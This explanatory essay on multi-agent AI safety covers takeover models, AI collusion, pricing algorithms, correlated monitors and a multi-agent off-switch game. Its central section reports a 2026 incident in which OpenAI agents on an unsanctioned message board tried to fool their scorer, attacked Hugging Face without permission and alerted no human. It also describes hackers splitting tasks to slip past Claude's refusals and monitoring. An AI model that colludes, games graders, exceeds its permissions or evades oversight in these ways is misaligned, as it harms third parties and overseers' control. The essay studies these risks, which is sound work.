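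Their Lag-Attack-Defense model has four durations. Takeoff time (TT) runs from an AGI's creation until it is acting on its own and able to plan an attack or a defence. Lag time (LT) is how much later the second AGI begins. Attack time (AT) and defence time (DT) are how long each takes to plan and carry out. The first AGI can strike at TT + AT, and the second is ready at LT + TT + DT. Takeoff time appears on both sides and cancels, so the outcome is unipolar if

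AT < LT + DT.

The attacker has an advantage because the defender starts late and still has to prepare its defence. Suppose the defender starts 42 days after the attacker and needs seven days to prepare. Its defence is ready on day 49, so an attack that takes 40 days succeeds, while one that takes 60 comes too late.

This is compatible with Bostrom's view that a fast takeoff favours a single winner. Takeoff time has dropped out, but speed still affects the other terms. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein note that attacks and defences will both take less time if the first AGIs are already very advanced when they begin to plan. If both times in the example fall to a tenth, to six days and less than one day, while the lag stays at 42 days, the slower attack succeeds too, because the leading system can disable its rivals before they catch up.

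Nobody knows these durations, so Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein show how to turn estimates of them into a probability of a unipolar outcome. One method is to ask which duration will be longest. If either the lag or the defence takes longer than the attack, the outcome is unipolar. Someone who expects a lag of months but attacks and defences of days might give these cases a combined probability of 92%. This is a minimum, because a lag and a defence that are each shorter than the attack can still add up to more than it. The other method represents each duration as a bell curve. If the averages are 60 for the lag, 6 for the attack and 3 for the defence, a unipolar outcome is almost certain. If the average lag is 15 and the average attack time is 30, the probability falls to about 0.3%.

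Cybersecurity offers some evidence on attack and defence. If an attacker and a defender each find only one flaw in a large program, they will probably find different ones, and the attack will succeed. A defender who can find nearly all the flaws will usually win, so heavy investment may favour defence. But defenders can find a flaw and still be too slow in getting the fix to users. Bogaart and colleagues describe a controlled test in which the open-weight model GLM 5.3 read security fixes for the Firefox browser that had not yet reached users, identified the flaws they repaired, and built working attacks on six versions for about $1,000 each.

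Disabling a browser falls far short of permanently disempowering a rival laboratory or a state, and nothing in the record shows how long disempowering one would take. The model also leaves out much of what people could do. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein acknowledge that humanity might decide not to build power-seeking AGIs, or might find ways to detect and disable them. An AI system that still obeyed its company would attack only if somebody ordered it to. In a near tie, the leader might not know it was ahead.

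Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein prefer a multipolar outcome because of a thought experiment. Suppose each new AGI has a 10% chance of being aligned with human values. If one AGI defeats all the others, humanity has a 10% chance of a good outcome. If a large population survives, about a tenth of its members will be on humanity's side, and people may be able to survive as part of a coalition, as small states do. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein concede that endless war between AGIs could reverse the conclusion. Their argument also relies on the law of large numbers, which requires the chances to be largely independent. If every developer used the same flawed training method, there would probably be a 10% chance that nearly all the AGIs were aligned and a 90% chance that nearly none were. Three companies with similar methods may therefore offer less safety than three whose chances of success are independent.

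### General intelligence from a patchwork

Tomašev and colleagues propose that the first AGI may not come from a single project with a lead over the others. Under their patchwork AGI hypothesis, a network of narrower agents may become generally intelligent first, perhaps without anyone intending it.

The hypothesis starts with agents dividing up work, as the four agents that produce the financial report do. Developers give a model instructions and tools, called scaffolding, that often improve its performance in one field but worsen it somewhat in others, so agents built on similar models can become specialists. The network could also include people. Tomašev and colleagues would still call it a patchwork AGI, in a weaker sense, if the agents set the goals and hired people only for narrow tasks.

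Cost is the second part of the argument. The most capable model is too expensive for most jobs, so businesses buy something cheaper that is good enough, and a market in specialised agents develops. These agents need to find and instruct each other, which shared protocols make possible. Tomašev and colleagues point to two such protocols, Anthropic's Model Context Protocol and Google's Agent2Agent, and think these standards may matter as much as the skills of the individual agents. The network will stay sparse if connecting an agent remains slow and expensive, but it could grow faster than the safeguards around it if connecting becomes almost free. The change could also come suddenly, when somebody introduces a better program for assigning tasks to existing agents.

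A patchwork AGI would be hard to recognise because there would be no single model to test. Tomašev and colleagues suggest looking for networks that routinely solve problems no member can solve alone, across enough fields to count as general. An observer could track the hardest tasks that groups of agents complete and how often new combinations of agents produce new abilities. Stable clusters of agents that exchange a lot of information would be another sign. Tomašev and colleagues admit that a patchwork AGI may emerge gradually, with no clear moment of arrival.

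The argument's weak point is now its premise that individual models have large gaps that other models can fill. When Tomašev and colleagues wrote, they could say that no single model came close to the full range of human abilities, and that most could not complete software tasks that take a person three hours. By late 2026, the best models often complete tasks that take a person a day or more, and one model can produce the whole financial report by itself.

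Single models still have gaps, but they tend to share them. Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks from its own work, ranging from graphic design to planning research. Mantell and Stewart report that the leading closed models did best at well-defined work such as coding and data analysis, and fell short on tasks that needed broader judgement. The newer models that Hong tested in November did not meet Epoch's standard for employees either. Handing a task from one model to another does not help much if both lack the same judgement. The models' strengths do differ somewhat. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that Astra set a record in mathematics but trailed Claude Fable 5.1 by three points in software engineering. Both models are still generalists that can do both kinds of work.

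The argument from cost has held up better, though not quite in the form Tomašev and colleagues gave it. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, write that Claude Fable 5.2 is already too expensive for many tasks. But the cheaper substitute need not be a specialist model. Artificial Analysis found that GPT-6.2 Sol, a general model from OpenAI, matched the company's earlier flagship at about 15% of the cost per task. Businesses that economise this way will run many agents, but most may be copies of a few general models with different tools and instructions.

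If so, AGI will probably arrive in single models before any patchwork of specialists achieves it. The hypothesis may be more plausible for superintelligence than for AGI. *After AGI*, a commentary on the DeepMind paper about what follows AGI, explains that its definition of superintelligence covers a collective of systems as well as a single system, if it outperforms large, well-coordinated groups of human experts in almost every field. A company could reach that standard by getting a huge number of copies of one human-level model to work together, without building a model much smarter than a person. That superintelligence would belong to one company but consist of many interacting agents.

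## When do many agents behave as one?

If a company runs ten million copies of one model, safety researchers can treat them as a single very capable system if the copies always act together, but they also have to study the group if the copies argue, specialise or imitate each other. This was a dispute between theorists for years, until July 2026, when more than a thousand agents at OpenAI began working together without permission and left a long written record.

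### Would rival superintelligences cooperate?

In *AGI Ruin*, a 2022 essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, formerly the Singularity Institute), Yudkowsky imagines 20 superintelligences with different goals and expects them to cooperate with each other but not with humanity. An agreement is worth making only if each side can tell whether the other will keep it. Superintelligences might be able to tell by reasoning about each other's code, but people could not do this reliably and so could not take part. Yudkowsky concludes that any system of sufficiently intelligent agents "can probably behave as a single agent".

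If so, having one AI check another would not keep people safe. Yudkowsky gives the example of an AI that designs tiny machines and secretly wants to fill the universe with staples. A second AI, which secretly wants paperclips, checks the designs. The designer could commit to giving half the universe to any checker that approves its work. If the checker can verify this commitment, it has a reason to pass a design that will kill everyone, even though the designer doesn't know what the checker wants.

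This argument requires both systems to gain from the deal. Suppose each values control of the future at 1 and anything else at 0. If people switch both systems off, each gets 0. If the systems remove the people and toss a coin for control, each can expect 0.5. Two systems with unrelated goals therefore have a reason to team up. If their goals were exactly opposed, each would value the other's victory at −1, and the coin toss would be worth 0, no better than being switched off. Designers could try to give systems opposite goals, but Yudkowsky doubts that anyone can specify the goals of a modern AI system that precisely.

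Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's hope that people could survive in a coalition with friendly AGIs faces the same difficulty. People would have to judge which systems to trust, and the systems would be better at judging each other. A reader's comment on *A common sense argument for mutually misaligned AGIs* compares humanity to the leader of a developing country who tries to play two rival industrial powers against each other. The two powers understand each other better than the leader understands either of them, and they see through the scheme.

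Drexler thinks designers can prevent *collusion*, which is cooperation between agents that harms others or that their operators did not approve. *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* uses an argument from the 2019 report on AI services to explain what would make collusion a losing strategy even for a self-interested superintelligence. Collusion is hard when it needs many participants and any one of them can ruin it. It is harder still if the participants have different training and opposing roles, can exchange little information, make one-off decisions, and do not all know what situation they are in.

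An engineering firm, for example, could ask several AI models to each propose a design for a dam and several others to look for faults. The critics would not know which model produced each design, remember earlier rounds, or be able to contact the designers. A dangerous design would get through only if every critic that noticed the danger kept quiet. Firms already have reasons to work like this, since competing proposals and independent critics also catch honest mistakes.

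Drexler and Yudkowsky disagree about whether the decisions of many AI systems can be kept independent. Suppose a plot needs 20 systems to keep quiet, and each has a 90% chance of doing so. If they decide independently, the plot survives with a probability of 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. If they all reach the same decision, the probability is 90%. Drexler's conditions are ways of keeping the decisions independent. Yudkowsky replies that very intelligent systems would not decide independently, because each could simulate the others and cooperate if it expected enough of them to cooperate too.

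Drexler was arguing against the claim that superintelligent systems will *always* collude, so one workable arrangement for preventing collusion is enough to refute it, even if other arrangements would fail. This argument is logically valid, but it is little help in predicting which arrangements developers will choose. Copies of one model with open communication are cheap and convenient, and they violate most of Drexler's conditions.

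The two also disagree about what to do before systems become so capable. Yudkowsky accepted that weaker systems might fail to cooperate, but asked how anyone would use them to stop stronger ones from destroying the world six months later. Drexler proposed having the weaker systems design and test defences, so that people have built them before any stronger system can attack. Yudkowsky would rather build one AI that thinks only about a narrow engineering problem. A system that watches other AIs for deception has to be good at reasoning about minds and deception, skills he would prefer it not to have.

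### What makes a group an agent?

Agents can all do the same thing without forming a larger agent. When a crowd runs from a fire, everyone heads for the exit, but the crowd has no plan. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit hold that a group is itself an agent if it has something like beliefs and aims, and acts on those aims based on its beliefs. A company can meet this standard by believing that a market is growing, aiming to enter it, and keeping to this plan while its staff come and go.

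List and Pettit show that a group cannot always get consistent beliefs by letting its members vote. Suppose three agents advise a firm that will launch a product only if it is safe and will sell.

| | Is it safe? | Will it sell? | Launch it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Agent B | Yes | No | No |
| Agent C | No | Yes | No |
| **Majority** | **Yes** | **Yes** | **No** |

Each agent is consistent, but the majority contradicts itself by holding that the product meets both requirements and that the firm should not launch it. To avoid this, the group could vote only on the first two questions and derive the answer to the third. It would then launch a product that two of its three members advised against. Predicting what the group will do therefore requires knowing how it makes decisions as well as what each member thinks.

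A decision procedure is one of five things that can make a group of AI agents behave as one. Shared weights are another, because copies of one model tend to respond the same way to the same input, even if they have never been in contact. Drexler accepts that copies can support each other's deceptions, and says that a system may have to count them as a single source of information. But copies with different tasks and histories can conflict, as two copies would if one were told to cut a budget and the other to spend it.

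Agents with a common goal have a reason to help each other, but they can still get in each other's way. Communication lets them pool discoveries and divide up work. The fifth factor is deference. Developers train some models to take on tasks that other agents assign, because a coding agent that splits up a job needs other agents to do the parts. A model that generalizes too broadly from this training may follow instructions from any agent it meets. A group that has four of these five factors but no way of settling disagreements can still take two incompatible actions at once.

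### The OpenAI–Hugging Face incident

Two reports from 26 August 2026 describe what the OpenAI agents did. One is OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The other is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* by Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), outside investigators, two from the AI testing organisation METR and one from the safety group Redwood Research. The investigators analysed about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning, along with the messages the agents sent each other.

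OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack software. On 7 and 8 July it began launching tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a set of exercises in which an agent has to retrieve a hidden piece of data by using one particular flaw in a program. Each agent was supposed to work alone. Some of the exercises were impossible. Of the 898 exercises, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93% of the exercises that agents later discussed with each other.

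On the evening of 8 July, an agent that had decided its exercise was impossible found a place where other agents could read its messages and asked for help there. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on this unsanctioned message board.

The agents soon found a way to obtain flags by cheating, but they had read the paper on ExploitGym and believed that an automated scorer would reject flags obtained that way. Hundreds of them set out to fool the scorer. On 11 July this effort grew into an attack on Hugging Face by about 700 agents, who hoped to find information there about how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not actually check how an agent had obtained its flag, so they could have passed by submitting the flags they already had.

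A division of labour appeared within a day. When the agent that had started the board was running out of its computing budget, it passed its notes to a new agent with the same exercise and a much larger budget, which became the main coordinator. While the coordinator was active, it sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the board, and the agents that accepted them often delegated parts to others. Of 30 agents that Wijk and colleagues picked at random, nine had received work that originated with this coordinator. It was less important in the attack itself, where other agents took over assigning roles.

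The agents also developed customs. An agent could post HOLD to ask others to wait or VETO to block a proposal, and could claim ownership of a shared file. In one case, an important file disappeared while its owner was not responding. A teammate had a spare copy but hesitated because the rule was that only the owner could replace the file. It looked up what another agent had done in a similar situation, announced a countdown, and replaced the file when nobody objected. The owner later returned and thanked the teammate.

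Some customs spread by imitation. The first agent to set up a personal mailbox never received a message in it. Five hours later a second agent set one up, apparently independently, and this time others copied it. On 13 July, after one agent had accidentally impersonated another, some agents began to sign their messages cryptographically. At least 19 published keys, although one agent accepted a signature without checking it.

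Many agents took risks for the group. To learn how the scorer worked, some agent had to try experiments that could ruin its own exercise. The coordinator appointed recruiters, who looked for agents with little budget left and urged them to volunteer. One agent promised to take part, then tried to delay, and apparently gave in after a recruiter told it that the result would save hundreds of others. Another agent tried a dangerous experiment and never reported back, and the rest warned each other not to repeat it. But the agent that had first proposed one type of experiment withdrew from its own trial, because the risk to its score seemed too high for what the others would learn.

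About 20% of the agents on the board were taking part in the attack on Hugging Face before one of them confirmed a first success on 11 July. Over 90% of the 533 agents active in the period that followed soon joined. Many recognised that the attack was outside their task, and one reasoned: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Another paused because it had no permission to harm a real company. A different agent then posted GO with a six-minute deadline, and the paused agent treated the message as authorisation.

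A few agents refused to take part in the attack, and some that did take part set limits. One proposed emailing the owner of a private dataset but first asked the board for consent. Another vetoed the idea as social engineering (manipulating people to gain access), and the email was never sent. OpenAI also reports that some agents took destructive action to stop the transfer of private data. No agent tried to alert a human, and Wijk and colleagues found only three to six transcripts in which an agent considered it. Some agents took their concerns to the board instead, as if it were the proper authority.

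Early on 12 July, a large share of the agents, including the main coordinators of the attack, stopped at the same moment. The investigators think an outside process probably ended the agents' runs. Activity fell sharply, and Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents on 13 July.

This account relies partly on AI analysis because the transcripts were too long for three people to read. Wijk and colleagues used agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the incident. These agents made errors, and the investigators could not rule out that the agents had lied. About 7% of the transcripts contained passages that the original agents had falsified as small tests. The message counts and the broad sequence of events are more reliable than the summaries of the agents' goals.

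### How close the swarm came to being one agent

The agents on the board partly met List and Pettit's standard. The group had a common aim and beliefs that outlasted the members who had formed them, including the false belief about the scorer. Wijk and colleagues judge that it reached milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached, even if it ran for a very long time. The group also dropped one line of work and moved hundreds of agents to another within hours.

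The group had capable organisers but a weak decision procedure and no way to discipline anyone, much like a large volunteer organisation. Nobody could enforce a HOLD, and OpenAI quotes an agent complaining that others had ignored its requests to pause and were blocking its team's work. One agent put a risky proposal to the board, allowed about 40 seconds for a veto, and went ahead when none came. The agents also signed their messages to prove who they were, which a single agent would not need to do.

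Drexler's conditions help explain why so many cooperated. Only one of the six clearly worked against collusion.

| What makes collusion hard | The agents in July 2026 |
|---|---|
| Many participants | About 1,200 |
| One defector can ruin it | Some refused, and the rest carried on |
| Different training and opposing roles | About 95% ran the same model, and none had the job of checking the others |
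| Little communication | An open board that any agent could read once it found it |
| One-off decisions | Several days of repeated contact |
| Little shared knowledge of the situation | Agents posted what they knew |

An agent that reported the others to OpenAI might have ruined their joint effort, but none tried. The designers had intended to keep the agents apart, which would have satisfied Drexler's condition on communication, but the agents got around the barrier. Anyone whose safety plan depends on separating agents therefore needs to show that the separation will hold when the agents try to get around it. The incident does not test Drexler's full proposal, which also calls for different models in opposing roles.

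It does not confirm Yudkowsky's account either. The agents did not read each other's code, verify each other's commitments or bargain over shares. Most gave away their discoveries, and few seemed to consider taking the benefits without contributing. Drexler and Yudkowsky both reason about systems that work out what they stand to gain, but these agents seem to have cooperated largely because they were disposed to help their peers. Such a disposition could produce collusion long before any system is intelligent enough for Yudkowsky's argument to apply.

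### One flawed model or a group effect?

If the trouble lay in one model that ran more than a thousand times, researchers could have found it by studying that model alone. Mallen and Gupta (2026) came close to this view in *Are we existentially threatened by the type of AI* on 23 July, before the detailed reports appeared. They thought the behaviour roughly fitted *score-seeking*, in which a model tries to get a high score from whatever is grading it, regardless of instructions or side effects. A *schemer*, by contrast, hides its misalignment during development to pursue a long-term aim.

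Some of the later evidence supports them. An analysis of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour found that 97 wanted information about the scorer or access to it. Only 25 mentioned an assignment from another agent, and 21 mentioned helping their peers. (An AI system classified the motives, and an agent could have several.) Agents had also communicated through earlier boards during training since May, and OpenAI's repairs in early July erased their messages. New agents built another board within days, which suggests that the tendency came from the model rather than from one unlucky conversation.

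The sacrifices are harder to explain as score-seeking. Many of the volunteers believed that the scorer would disqualify them anyway, so they may have thought they had little to lose. But that does not explain why an agent would spend its budget on another agent's exercise. Mallen and Gupta allowed for something like this when they wrote that training in multi-agent settings might lead score-seekers to collude. OpenAI now believes that the unauthorised communication began when agents generalised from such training. Its monitors found that severe cases became more common during a training run that contributed to the main model.

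In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, Anderson, a research strategist at the Cooperative AI Foundation, gives more weight to the group. Anderson argues that the swarm made the agents' individual failings worse, because they took their peers' participation as a reason to continue and used methods that others had discovered. Anderson leaves open whether contact with the swarm made each agent behave worse or the swarm was itself an agent, less aligned than its members, and concedes that agents probably found the board only if they were already looking for a way to cheat. Peer influence may have been strong because it justified what they were doing anyway.

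Anderson also reports a similar case outside OpenAI, in which the UK's AI Security Institute found copies of Anthropic's Mythos 5 using public code repositories to coordinate across separate test runs. If several companies train their models to work in teams, several may have taught them to coordinate when they shouldn't. Anderson would find this less worrying than if models had learned during training that secret cooperation is generally useful.

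Another concern is that swarms might indirectly lead to an AI takeover. Oak Hu and Alex Mallen wrote about this risk in August 2026, and Anderson builds loosely on their argument. An agent with an ambitious goal is more likely to need help, so it has more reason to recruit others. Ambitious goals may also spread faster within a swarm, and if developers shut down the swarms they notice, the most persistent and secretive ones will survive. Anderson admits that the July agents are mixed evidence for this. They sought each other out when they were stuck, as predicted, but for days their goal was no more ambitious than a passing score.

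A takeover could happen indirectly, without the AI systems involved ever planning one. Mallen and Gupta worry that companies will rely on similar models to do safety research during an intelligence explosion. Models that optimize only for their scores could produce work that looks successful but leaves the real problems unsolved, and people might have no better systems to use. Cotra, one of the outside investigators, was more alarmed about the incident itself, writing that it "feels like it's more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover", as quoted in the technology newsletter Platformer.

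Sceptics object to the way people talk about the agents. Newport, in *Are We at War with AI Agent “Civilizations”?*, criticises commentators who described the message boards as a series of secret civilisations, and blames years of stories about superintelligent AI escaping human control. In AI Now Institute's *What really happened when OpenAI bots escaped a cybersecurity test*, Heidy Khlaaf, a former safety engineer at OpenAI, says that talk of autonomy and intent lets the company avoid responsibility for neglecting basic engineering. The warning matters for anyone who uses words such as "altruism" and "peers" for these agents, since the agents learned to write from human text. But Khlaaf's claim about the engineering and Anderson's claim about the group may both be right. Researchers can study the agents' behaviour to find out whether connected agents do more damage than isolated ones, without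 deciding whether the agents intend anything.

### Comparisons that would separate the explanations

The most useful comparison is between isolated and connected agents that have the same model, exercises and computing budget. If isolated agents try to attack outside companies as often as connected ones, the behavior comes from the model. If connected agents try much more often, connecting them contributes to the behavior. Researchers should count attempts as well as successes, because an isolated agent might be equally willing to attack but less able to succeed.

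The July records alone cannot settle this. Wijk and colleagues studied agents that had found the board, and most of those had been looking for ways to cheat. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, so its records might show what happened to agents that were given the same impossible exercises but never found the board. These would be an imperfect control group, since the agents that found the board may have been more persistent. An experiment could avoid this problem by randomly choosing which agents see a board.

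Such an experiment should also separate the effect of information from that of peer influence. The jump from 20% to over 90% participation followed the news that the first step had worked. Some agents may have joined because the attack had become possible, and others because their peers were doing it. Researchers could give the news to one set of agents in an unsigned document and to another set in messages from enthusiastic peers. If only the second set joined in, peer influence would be the cause. A third set could get messages from peers that had refused, which would test whether good behaviour spreads as easily as bad.

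Researchers could test how much collective behavior depends on shared weights by mixing models from different developers. About 5% of the agents in the attack ran GPT-5.6 Sol, so agents did not need identical weights to take part, but both models came from OpenAI and may have had similar training. Researchers could also test OpenAI's explanation by comparing versions of one model with and without training in teamwork.

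Mallen and Gupta also asked whether the same model would have reported the attack if its job had been to monitor the agents. A little evidence comes from Wijk and colleagues, who used GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse the transcripts. They found that it made mistakes and adopted the agents' point of view too readily, but they noticed no specific lie. But it was working for investigators after the event, when it could not join in. A proper test would give the monitor access to the board while the agents were still active, and compare it with a monitor from another company.

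The results would help researchers decide what to study. If isolated agents were as dangerous as connected ones, developers could do most of the safety work by training and testing one model at a time. But if agents that behaved well alone joined in harmful behavior when connected to others, a model could pass every individual test and still be unsafe to run in large numbers.

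## What can go wrong in a group whose members are each safe?

A property *composes* if a group has it whenever every member has it. Spending limits compose. If each of ten agents spends at most $100, together they spend at most $1,000. Many safety properties don't compose, so a group can lack one even when every member has it. This is called *non-composition*.

For example, agents that each refuse harmful requests can still carry out a harmful task together. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that the hacking group GTG-1002 had used its Claude model for an espionage campaign. According to Anderson, the hackers had Claude divide the work into harmless-looking pieces and then gave the pieces to other Claude agents. This got them past both the agents' refusals and Anthropic's monitoring.

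A group can also have a dangerous ability that none of its members has. Hammond and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment by Jones and others, who combined a capable model that refused harmful requests with a weaker one that had lost its safeguards. Each model alone succeeded in writing code with security holes in less than 3% of attempts, but together they succeeded in 43%. The capable model did the difficult but innocent-looking parts, and the weaker one did the rest.

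Both of these groups had someone directing them toward harm. But a group can also cause harm when everyone is using their agent for its ordinary purpose.

### Sellers that never talk to each other

Suppose *n* sellers offer the same product and have the same costs. Each seller tells its pricing agent to earn as much profit as it can. If all the agents charge the monopoly price, each earns an equal share of the monopoly profit *M*, or *M*/*n* per period. An agent that charges slightly less than the others takes the whole market and earns almost *M*, but only for one period. The others then cut their prices to cost, and no agent makes a profit from then on.

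The better choice depends on how much later profits matter. Let the discount factor *δ*, a number between 0 and 1, be the value today of a dollar of profit in the next period. Holding the price is then worth

*M*/*n* + *δM*/*n* + *δ*²*M*/*n* + … = *M* / (*n*(1 − *δ*)),

while undercutting is worth *M*. Holding the price pays if the first amount is at least as large as the second, which means that

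*δ* ≥ 1 − 1/*n*.

For sellers to hold the monopoly price, the discount factor must be at least 0.67 with three sellers and 0.875 with eight. Suppose three sellers share a monopoly profit of $90 a week, so each gets $30. With a discount factor of 0.5, an agent's weekly payments are worth $60 today, so it earns more by undercutting the others and taking the full $90. With a discount factor of 0.9, the payments are worth $300, so it holds the price.

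Fast agents make high prices easier to sustain, because an agent that undercuts the others has less time to profit before they respond. Suppose the owners value next year's profit at 90% of this year's. If sellers change their prices once a year, up to ten of them can hold the monopoly price. If they change prices every day, undercutting gains an agent only one day's profit before the others respond. The discount factor from one day to the next is about 0.9997, so more than 3,000 sellers can hold the monopoly price.

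Every agent in this example does what its owner asked, and the agents send each other no messages, yet buyers still pay the monopoly price. Someone who inspected a single agent would find a program that charges a profitable price and responds when competitors cut theirs, as an honest shopkeeper might.

If the condition holds, the high price can last, but the agents may not arrive at it. Selling at cost is also stable, because a seller that raises its price alone loses all its customers. With thousands of sellers, one mistake or one new seller could start a price war. Experiments and market data are therefore needed to find out whether pricing agents learn to keep prices high.

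### Checkers that fail together

Developers often have several agents check the same piece of work. Suppose three checkers each miss 1% of dangerous plans. If their failures are independent, the probability that all three miss the same dangerous plan is 0.01³, or one in a million.

Now suppose that a tenth of each checker's failures come from a flaw that all three share. About one dangerous plan in a thousand then gets past all three, a thousand times as many as the designer expected. The other failures, 0.9% for each checker, coincide by chance less than once in a million plans, so they add almost nothing. Adding seven more checkers with the same flaw would not help, but fixing half of the shared failures would roughly halve the risk.

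The three checkers together are still ten times safer than one alone, but people may rely on them as if they were ten thousand times safer. Gradient Institute's *Scaling sameness* points out that a correlated failure can look like genuine agreement. If failures are independent and one checker misses a dangerous plan, at least one of the others will almost always catch it. With the shared flaw, all three approve the plan in about one in ten of these cases, and the operator sees no reason to look further.

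Hammond and colleagues point out that agents are likely to share flaws because many run on a few similar models, and even models from different developers have learned from much of the same data. Agents can also share an environment. Anderson gives the example of a code repository that many agents at an AI company use. If something in it causes one agent to misbehave, it may affect all of them at once.

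Anderson argues that this weakens a common reassurance about current models. Companies may have evidence that a model does not pursue a hidden goal from one task to the next, but many copies could still go wrong together without any lasting goal if the same situation triggers bad behavior in all of them. Anderson therefore recommends monitoring agents with a different model, preferably one from a different family. Anderson also cites a more reassuring 2026 study by Papadopoulos and colleagues, which found that harmful ideas spreading between agents were easy to contain, though Anderson suspects that realistic spread is hard to simulate.

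### Failure modes and risk factors

Hammond and colleagues sort group failures by whether the agents share a goal and whether people want them to cooperate.

*Miscoordination* occurs when agents have the same goal but choose incompatible actions. Driving on the left or the right is safe as long as everyone uses the same side. Hammond and colleagues trained one model on the American rule of pulling over to the right for an ambulance and another on an Indian rule of pulling over to the left. In simulated road scenes, this pair failed to clear a path 31 times out of 40, while models without this training failed twice.

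*Conflict* occurs when agents with different goals end up with one outcome when another possible outcome would have made at least one of them better off and none worse off. This doesn't require hostility. For example, an AI assistant could book a table at every restaurant in town, let its user decide later where to eat, and cancel the other bookings. If everyone's assistant did this, people would struggle to find a table while many tables stood empty.

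*Collusion* is unwanted cooperation, as when the pricing agents keep prices at the monopoly level. Hammond and colleagues cite a study of German petrol stations, many of which adopted pricing algorithms from 2017. In markets with two competitors, adoption raised profit margins by 28%.

Miscoordination should become less common as models improve, because agents with the same goal can tell each other their plans. But more capable agents may make conflict and collusion worse, since these problems come from the agents' goals rather than a lack of skill.

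Hammond and colleagues also describe seven risk factors that can lead to these failures. The factors overlap, and several may contribute to the same event.

| Risk factor | What it means | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Information asymmetries | One agent knows something important that another doesn't | A buyer's agent can't tell whether a seller is honest about a used car, so a good car goes unsold |
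| Network effects | The pattern of connections changes what the group does | AI models rewrote news articles eight times in a row, and the share of factual questions a model could answer correctly from the text fell from 96% to under 60% |
| Selection pressures | Training and competition favour some traits over others | Developers keep the agents that beat their rivals, and these turn out to be the aggressive or deceptive ones |
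| Destabilising dynamics | Agents react to each other in ways that run out of control | Two pricing bots on Amazon responded to each other until both were asking $24 million for a biology textbook |
| Commitment and trust | Agents can't make believable promises, or make promises they can't take back | The Soviet Union built an automated system to guarantee a nuclear launch if its leaders could no longer order one |
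| Emergent agency | The group has goals or abilities that no member has | Separate tools for planning research, predicting the properties of molecules and making chemicals could together produce a dangerous new compound |
| Multi-agent security | Connected agents give attackers new methods and new targets | One doctored image could spread harmful instructions through a network of up to a million agents |

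The evidence for these factors varies widely. Destabilising dynamics have already occurred in real markets. On 6 May 2010, the US stock market lost about $1 trillion in 15 minutes while automated programs traded at high speed. Later studies concluded that the programs contributed to the crash by exploiting temporary imbalances in the market, but did not cause it. Hammond and colleagues knew of no case of emergent agency involving advanced AI agents when they wrote in early 2025. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 may be an example.

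The taxonomy lists problems to look for but does not show how likely each one is. Hammond and colleagues say that finding out will require new tests, because developers mostly test their systems in isolation.

### Agents that would each accept an off switch

Corrigibility may also fail to carry over from individual agents to a group. As the first section described, a single agent can be made to accept being switched off by leaving it uncertain about what people want. In *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026) asked whether this still works with two agents.

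In the version with one agent, the agent can act, wait for a person's approval or switch itself off. Switching off is worth 0. The agent doesn't know what acting is worth, but its beliefs form a bell curve with mean *μ* and standard deviation *σ*. The person knows the true value and usually makes the right decision, but sometimes makes a mistake. The larger the number *β*, the more erratic the person is. Agrawal and colleagues prove that the agent will wait if

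|*μ*| ≤ *σ*² / (2*β*).

An uncertain agent therefore waits, because the person's knowledge is worth the risk of a mistake. An agent confident that its action is good acts without asking, and one confident that its action is bad switches itself off. If *σ* and *β* are both 1, the threshold is 0.5, so an agent that expects its action to be worth 0.4 waits, and one that expects 0.6 acts.

Now suppose there are two such agents, and each expects its own action to be worth 0.4. Either would wait if the other were switched off. But suppose doing both actions brings a bonus of 0.15. An agent that expects the other to act then expects its own action to add 0.55, which is above the threshold, so it acts too. The agents can then both act without permission, each because it expects the other to. Their uncertainty and the off switch are the same as before, but the value each agent's action adds now depends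 on what the other does.

Agrawal and colleagues' main example is a firm with two possible advertising campaigns. Each agent controls one campaign, and a single manager oversees both. Each agent expects its own campaign to be worth 0.48 and the other −0.48. If both campaigns run, they share a budget, and the result is 40% of the first campaign's value plus 60% of the second's. The table gives the result each agent expects, with agent 1's first.

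| | Agent 2 acts | Agent 2 waits | Agent 2 switches off |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 acts** | −0.10, 0.10 | 0.41, 0.03 | 0.48, −0.48 |
| **Agent 1 waits** | −0.18, 0.39 | 0.39, 0.40 | 0.49, 0.01 |
| **Agent 1 switches off** | −0.48, 0.48 | 0.01, 0.49 | 0, 0 |

If the other agent is off, each agent prefers waiting (0.49) to acting (0.48), so each is corrigible on its own. But if both are waiting, agent 1 can raise its expected result from 0.39 to 0.41 by acting. Once agent 1 acts, agent 2 also does better by acting, because it expects 0.10 instead of 0.03. The only stable outcome is that both launch their campaigns without asking, although each would have expected more if both had waited. An agent that waits lets the manager run only the other agent's campaign, which the waiting agent believes will lose money.

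This result assumes that there is one manager and that both agents receive the same true payoff, disagreeing only about what it will be. They know each other's beliefs, but they choose at the same time, cannot communicate and do not learn from each other's behaviour. They must also believe that the manager makes mistakes, because an agent that trusted the manager to choose perfectly would lose nothing by waiting. The agents in the example were barely willing to wait even before they interacted, since 0.48 is close to the threshold of 0.5.

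If the agents' payoffs add up, as they might if the two campaigns had separate budgets and customers, a group of any size is corrigible if and only if each member is. Agrawal and colleagues regard this as a fragile special case. They report the failure under many other ways of combining payoffs, including taking the larger or the smaller of the two. But these results are about idealised agents that maximise expected value, and they do not show how often groups of language models would behave this way.

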